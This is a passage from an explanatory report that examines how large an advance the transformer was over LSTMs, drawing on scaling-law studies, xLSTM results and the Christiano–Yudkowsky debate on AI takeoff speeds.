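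Early evidence was mixed on whether better architectures make error fall faster with scale. Joel Hestness and colleagues showed in 2017 that the error of LSTM language models fell smoothly along a power-law curve as training data increased, so predictable scaling didn't begin with the transformer. In their tests, better architectures lowered the curve without making it steeper. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words, where the transformers kept benefiting from the extra context. For speech, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found a steeper curve for transformers in 2021, with an exponent of 0.197 against 0.167 for LSTMs.

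The fullest comparison on text comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a collection of web pages, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. Their fitted curves were

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 C^(−0.093)

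With these exponents, the gain grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's budget grows tenfold. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times as efficient at 2.5, which takes more computation to reach. Extending the curves to the budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

The transformer in this comparison had several improvements from after 2017, which could have inflated the gap. Gundlach and colleagues checked this by reversing four of them, including changes to the activation function and the position encoding. The older version needed only 1.33 times as much computation as the newer one, and its exponent was almost the same, at 0.089. Multiplying the separately measured effects of the four changes gives a factor of 3.55, so this method can overstate the combined effect of improvements.

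For 2023, the authors extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. They attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to early transformers. A better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds a factor of about 2.6.

Earlier estimates of the transformer's contribution are similar to the figure for 2017. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and colleagues put it at 60 times in 2024, and Sanderson and colleagues at 20 to 50 times in 2025, for budgets around 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The figure of 352 times doesn't conflict with these, because it is for a budget more than a thousand times larger.

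A single invention can also look like continuing progress if its advantage grows with compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the example of developers who switch to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger by 2025, measuring progress against LSTMs will show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even though the algorithms stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case, in which a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs but stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

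### How far to trust the extrapolation

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Judging by the settings, the largest runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the 2023 estimate extends the curves across about five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. When they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the constant A fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, although this also changed the predicted losses in the range they had measured.

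The LSTM is the other weak point. It had no attention and lacked most of what Chen and colleagues had added to their recurrent translator. It had only one layer because two layers did worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes tested. But the settings imply that about 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters were in its table of word vectors, leaving little more than a million for the recurrent network. The largest transformer had roughly 16 million outside its table. The 352 therefore measures the gap between a plain LSTM and an entire transformer, including its depth, residual connections and normalisation, and doesn't show how much of that gap is due to self-attention.

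The training passages were only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so the transformer had little chance to use distant context, where Kaplan and colleagues had found its main advantage. But the LSTM's error signal travelled back only 32 tokens, which limited what it could learn from even these short passages. Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that a more thorough search for training settings might narrow the gap.

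### Recurrent networks since the transformer

The experiments above leave out recurrent designs developed after 2017. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares one such design, xLSTM, with transformers at far larger sizes. The xLSTM layers use a memory called mLSTM, a table of fast weights with gates that fade old contents. Unlike the 1997 LSTM, mLSTM can process a whole passage in parallel during training.

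The team made 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs of computation. The transformers followed the design of Meta's Llama 2. xLSTM had a lower loss than the transformers at equal computation across the whole range. It also kept improving at a steady rate when the team trained small models on far more text than is optimal for a given amount of computation, as developers often do to make a model cheaper to run.

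xLSTM's advantage seems to come from using less computation to move information between words, which allows a larger network for the same total computation. For a given amount of computation, the best xLSTM model had more parameters than the best transformer, and the two designs performed about equally well at the same size when each had its compute-optimal amount of training. The difference grows with the length of the text. As Beck and colleagues lengthened the passages from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given amount of computation got smaller, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

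The comparison may favor xLSTM, because its developers, including LSTM co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter, helped write the paper, and both designs used a training recipe derived from xLSTM's own. Average loss can also hide difficulty retrieving one exact detail from a long text, the usual weakness of a fixed-size memory.

Even so, a recurrent network that matches transformers at billions of parameters is good evidence that self-attention isn't necessary for low loss at that scale, but weaker evidence that researchers could have done without the transformer in 2017. xLSTM alternates its memory layers with feed-forward layers, as the transformer does with attention, and its developers could draw on eight years of work on transformers. The LSTMs in use in 2017 lacked both xLSTM's parallel training and its table-shaped memory.

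## The argument that its ancestry makes the transformer incremental

Some people infer from this history that the transformer was a small step. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. By early 2017, other researchers had published nearly all of the transformer's parts.
2. Rivals were close behind. Facebook's convolutional translator, which also did without recurrence, came out a month earlier.
3. If the eight Google researchers hadn't combined the parts, someone else soon would have.
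4. So the transformer was one step among many, and no large jump took place.

Others had published most of the parts, rivals were close, and it's a reasonable guess that someone else would have combined the parts before long. But if another team had published the transformer in 2018, performance would have jumped then instead, so the advance could be large even if its inventors were replaceable. The argument is stronger if the other route would have been more gradual, with several groups each removing a little of the recurrence. Even then, someone has to measure how much better the combination performed, because its ancestry doesn't show that.

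How big a step the transformer was matters to people who forecast whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or suddenly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) begins with a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention builds on earlier ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has since defended a version of the gradual view.

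*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, explains that a large jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) could give one party a decisive advantage over everyone else, or make a single deployment decide the outcome. AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. AI Impacts found no convincing reason to expect a large jump toward AGI, but would consider one more likely if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Machine translation in 2017 was such a measure, so the transformer is an obvious case to check.

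### Claims about credit and claims about size

Much of what people say about the transformer's ancestry concerns credit. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in December 2024 that he had always found it a little surprising that the 2014 translation paper gets about 100 times less attention than "Attention Is All You Need". In the same post he called the attention mechanism a major advance in network design, so he was shifting credit for a big step from the 2017 paper to the 2014 one, not arguing that the step was small.

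Karpathy also published an email in which Bahdanau describes how he arrived at attention. Bahdanau was an intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory and doubted that a network could cram a sentence into one vector. His first idea was a pair of cursors, one moving through the source text and one through the translation. He had five weeks left and couldn't build that in time, so he tried moving both cursors in step, which sort of worked. Then he thought of letting the decoder learn where to look, partly inspired by school translation exercises in which his eyes went back and forth between two texts. He wrote this search as a softmax and a weighted average, and it worked on the first try.

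He calls attention a "nearly obvious idea" that needed only fast enough GPUs and people who took deep learning seriously. The timing supports him, since about six weeks later he saw the same mechanism in Alex Graves's work on Neural Turing Machines, which Graves had reached from a different direction. If two groups invented it independently within months, a third would probably have done so soon.

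But the email is much weaker evidence about 2017. Bahdanau says he didn't foresee that attention could be a network's core operation, and that when he saw the transformer paper he told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead. He knew attention as well as anyone and had three years to take the next step himself.

Schmidhuber's claim is also about credit. Even if he is entirely right about 1991, translation systems could still have improved a lot in 2017.

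François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, comes closer to the full argument. In a 2024 post quoted in beefman's forum thread *Were RNNs all we needed?*, he argued that many recent designs roughly match transformers, and that this proves architecture isn't fundamentally important. He thinks data matters far more. The xLSTM results support his premise, but a match in 2025 is poor evidence of how far the transformer led its rivals in 2017.

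### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

In an online discussion in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet they could make about AI progress. Christiano thought that clever ideas rarely deliver large gains in a field where many people are already competing. He said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, a single clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on computation.

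Christiano first set aside the step from LSTMs to transformers because "the quantitative effect size isn't that big". When Yudkowsky asked whether transformers would have passed the threshold in the year they came out, Christiano guessed not, but he changed his mind after looking at the translation results. He read them as a gain of about 100 times on English to German and about 10 times on English to French. He admitted this surprised him and counted it as evidence against his own view, though only one data point among many.

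Yudkowsky suggested that someone check the figure, even though it helped his side. He was right to, because the same results support estimates from no saving to a several-hundredfold saving.

Christiano still predicted that such wins would shrink. He said the transformer and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, were both big wins by groups that were small relative to their fields, but the transformer's win was much smaller. He expected later wins to be smaller still as more people and money came in. For machine translation, he guessed that the advantage from a new idea was already equivalent to less than a 10-fold increase in computation, and for economically transformative tasks he expected less than a 2-fold increase. He summed up the transformer's intellectual history as "take the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention".

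Yudkowsky expected more breaks of that size. He thought many more ideas like the transformer were left to find, and that AGI would need at least one more big insight and perhaps as many as four. He compared such breaks to the Wright Flyer, the first successful powered aeroplane. The Wright brothers didn't need a new kind of steel to build a machine that flew when earlier ones hadn't.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who also took part, replied that Christiano's view allows for such moments. The first flight broke records that few people were competing for, and aircraft took years to change the travel industry. Christiano expects smooth progress on things that many people are working hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile.

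Developments since then mostly fit Christiano's forecast, with one possible exception. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the other changes they tested each gave less than a twofold gain. Even the Chinchilla rebalancing, at 3.7 times, fell just under his threshold. But they also cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. Reasoning models cost more to run, and it's debatable whether they count as a single clever innovation, but a gain of that size from a change in method is roughly what Yudkowsky expected.

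### Whether recurrent networks would have stalled

A commenter, apparently the essayist Gwern Branwen, objected that Christiano shouldn't have set the transformer aside. Recurrent networks were "not a tweak or two away" from transformers, he wrote. Hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and OpenAI's scaling results suggested that larger ones would gain little. He imagined OpenAI spending $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3, seeing it fail, and giving up. He thought we could see what would have happened "by simply looking", because no better recurrent network had appeared to keep progress on trend.

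Christiano answered that looking can't settle the matter, because the outcome depends on what researchers would have done instead. LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017. He asked whether, in the imagined world, nobody had taken up attention at all, or everyone used it between two sentences without ever trying it within one. The second possibility is hard to believe, since Cheng, Parikh and their colleagues had published work using self-attention by 2016.

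Christiano's argument is stronger. Once transformers were winning, researchers had little reason to spend years improving recurrent networks, so the lack of good ones in 2021 is partly a result of the transformer's success. The results for RNMT+ and xLSTM suggest that recurrent networks still had room to improve. Branwen himself later wrote that most of his knowledge of transformers could have been swapped for knowledge of recurrent networks or other designs "with little damage".

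Everything that either of them cited is compatible with progress having been delayed by several years without the transformer.

### Old parts, hindsight and slow precursors

Yudkowsky's point about the Wright Flyer is right that knowing how well each part worked in earlier systems doesn't tell you how well the whole will work. This applies to the transformer because a network with even one recurrent layer still has to process the words in order. Training becomes parallel only once every recurrent layer is removed, so adding attention to an LSTM, as researchers did from 2014 to 2016, wasn't enough. But Facebook's team had replaced recurrent layers with convolutions a month before the transformer, so even this part of the gain wasn't unique to it.

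Inventions also tend to look more obvious afterwards. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, a 2025 proposal for a tutorial on Branwen's website, lays out an imaginary route to the design. It starts with counting short runs of words, then moves to learned word vectors, convolutions, and MLP-Mixer, a network that mixes all positions using fixed weights. Letting the weights depend on the words gives dynamic convolutions, and extending those to the whole text gives self-attention. Each step fixes a fault in the one before, which makes the transformer seem almost inevitable.

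The transformer's designers did not follow this path. According to the proposal, they found the transformer through a huge amount of trial and error. Two of the steps that make the path look natural, dynamic convolutions (2019) and MLP-Mixer (2021), came after the transformer. The proposal also calls the move from dynamic convolutions to queries, keys and values the trickiest step. But this objection to the incremental view is weaker than it first appears, because Bahdanau and others had already made the hardest move by 2015, and the Google team could build on their work.

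Precursors that did little for years may be evidence of a jump, although people often cite them as evidence of gradual progress. Few people invest in a new technology while it is worse than the old one. When it becomes competitive, money and effort move to it quickly, which surprises anyone who was watching only the old technology.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes a clear example. For about eighty years, passenger liners crossed the Atlantic a little faster each time. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it could have crossed. Early aeroplanes lacked the range, so their improving speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when Alcock and Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at around four times the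 speed of the fastest liner. That flight advanced the record by more than a century of progress at the old rate, after sixteen years of steady improvement in aeroplanes.

The transformer fits this pattern only loosely. People were using attention widely within two years of the 2014 paper, so it didn't sit unused while it got better. Schmidhuber's fast weights did sit mostly unused for decades, but softmax attention, not fast weights, took over in 2017. The closest parallel to the aeroplane's range is probably the GPU, because hardware improvements that helped LSTMs a little could help transformers a lot.

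### The jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts has a way to make "incremental" more precise. It measures a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In 2007, for example, a chess program made a bit over five years of progress at once. AI Impacts considers jumps of more than about ten years rare on measures that people care about.

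Grace's survey of nearly forty technologies found ten jumps that each equaled more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. The survey overstates how common such jumps are, because Grace and her colleagues partly chose technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. AlexNet, which many people consider the start of modern deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend.

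AI Impacts hasn't published a figure for the transformer, so the estimates below are this report's rough arithmetic, based on other people's rates. Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the transformer, and dividing ln(60) by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor gives the equivalent number of years. They also estimate that algorithms as a whole became 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Computation for notable models grew by 4.1 times a year, which makes the combined growth about 10 times a year.

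| Progress counted | Yearly rate | Years needed for a 60-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 2.5 times | 4.5 |
| Algorithms, without the transformer's own 60-fold gain | 1.7 times | 7.6 |
| Algorithms and computation | 10 times | 1.8 |
| Algorithms and computation, without the 60-fold gain | 7 times | 2.1 |

The 22,000 includes the transformer itself, so using 2.5 times a year makes the jump look smaller than it was. Taking the transformer's 60 out of the total corrects for that, but the resulting rate still mixes the years before and after 2017. AI Impacts' measure is meant to use only earlier progress.

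The first two rows could also be too low. In Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, everything except the transformer gives a combined gain of only about 9.5 times over the eleven years, or 1.2 times a year. At that rate, their 77-fold gain for 2017 would equal about 21 years of algorithmic progress, well over ten. But their accounting falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5 and leaves out earlier improvements to LSTMs, so 1.2 is almost certainly too slow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives another reason for caution. It lists three published estimates in which the computation needed halves every six to eight months, and argues that their agreement is an illusion, because one measures the cost of running models and the two on training are misleading in different ways.

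The estimates that include computation vary much less. Even with the 77-fold gain and the rate of 1.2, they give only 2.7 years. They also better reflect what people saw at the time, because the best available system improves through both better algorithms and larger budgets. In 2025, the AI researcher Thomas Kwa similarly saw no clear break at the arrival of transformers in a graph of the best perplexity by date. He saw only a possible change of slope, which might be an artefact of the measurements.

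On this evidence, the transformer put language technology perhaps two or three years ahead of its trend. That is a large gain for one paper by eight people, but far smaller than the gains from the events on Grace's list.

### What a steeper curve does to the argument

When Christiano dismissed the transformer in 2021, he made one exception, saying he would be surprised if an innovation turned an algorithm that wasn't scaling into one that was. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues reported different scaling exponents, which bear directly on that exception.

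Read literally, his description doesn't fit the transformer, because LSTMs did scale. With the published exponents, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 31,000 times as much computation for an LSTM and about 1,700 times for a transformer. If computing budgets grow by 4.1 times a year, they would be large enough for the transformer in a little over five years and for the LSTM in a little over seven. This assumes that the LSTM curve continues far beyond the sizes anyone tested, which Branwen would dispute.

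The exponents are a more serious problem for Christiano's threshold, because he compared the transformer's advantage with a fixed number, 4, and that advantage grows with the compute budget. An idea could therefore fall below the threshold when it first appears and pass it a few years later. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in 2021, when he asked about an innovation whose first demonstration works only slightly better than the old method. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers who test at small scale may overlook such ideas. They attribute 72% of the gains they measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers, and describe algorithmic progress as "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest.

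However, a growing advantage can arrive gradually, because people get the extra gain only as fast as they increase their budgets. They then see a trend get steeper over several years rather than a sudden jump. Grace found that sudden jumps and changes in growth rate often occur together. Of the fifteen trends with a sharp change in growth rate, fourteen had a discontinuity at the same point as at least one such change.

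Christiano also described what it would take for an idea like the transformer to cause a sudden takeoff. Researchers would have to be using something like 10³⁰ operations on methods that stop improving at 10²⁵, so that a better method could use all that computation at once. Translation in 2017 was nothing like that, since the big transformer took no more computation to train than some of the systems it beat. GPT-3 took more than ten thousand times as much, but OpenAI didn't train it until three years later, after building two smaller models.
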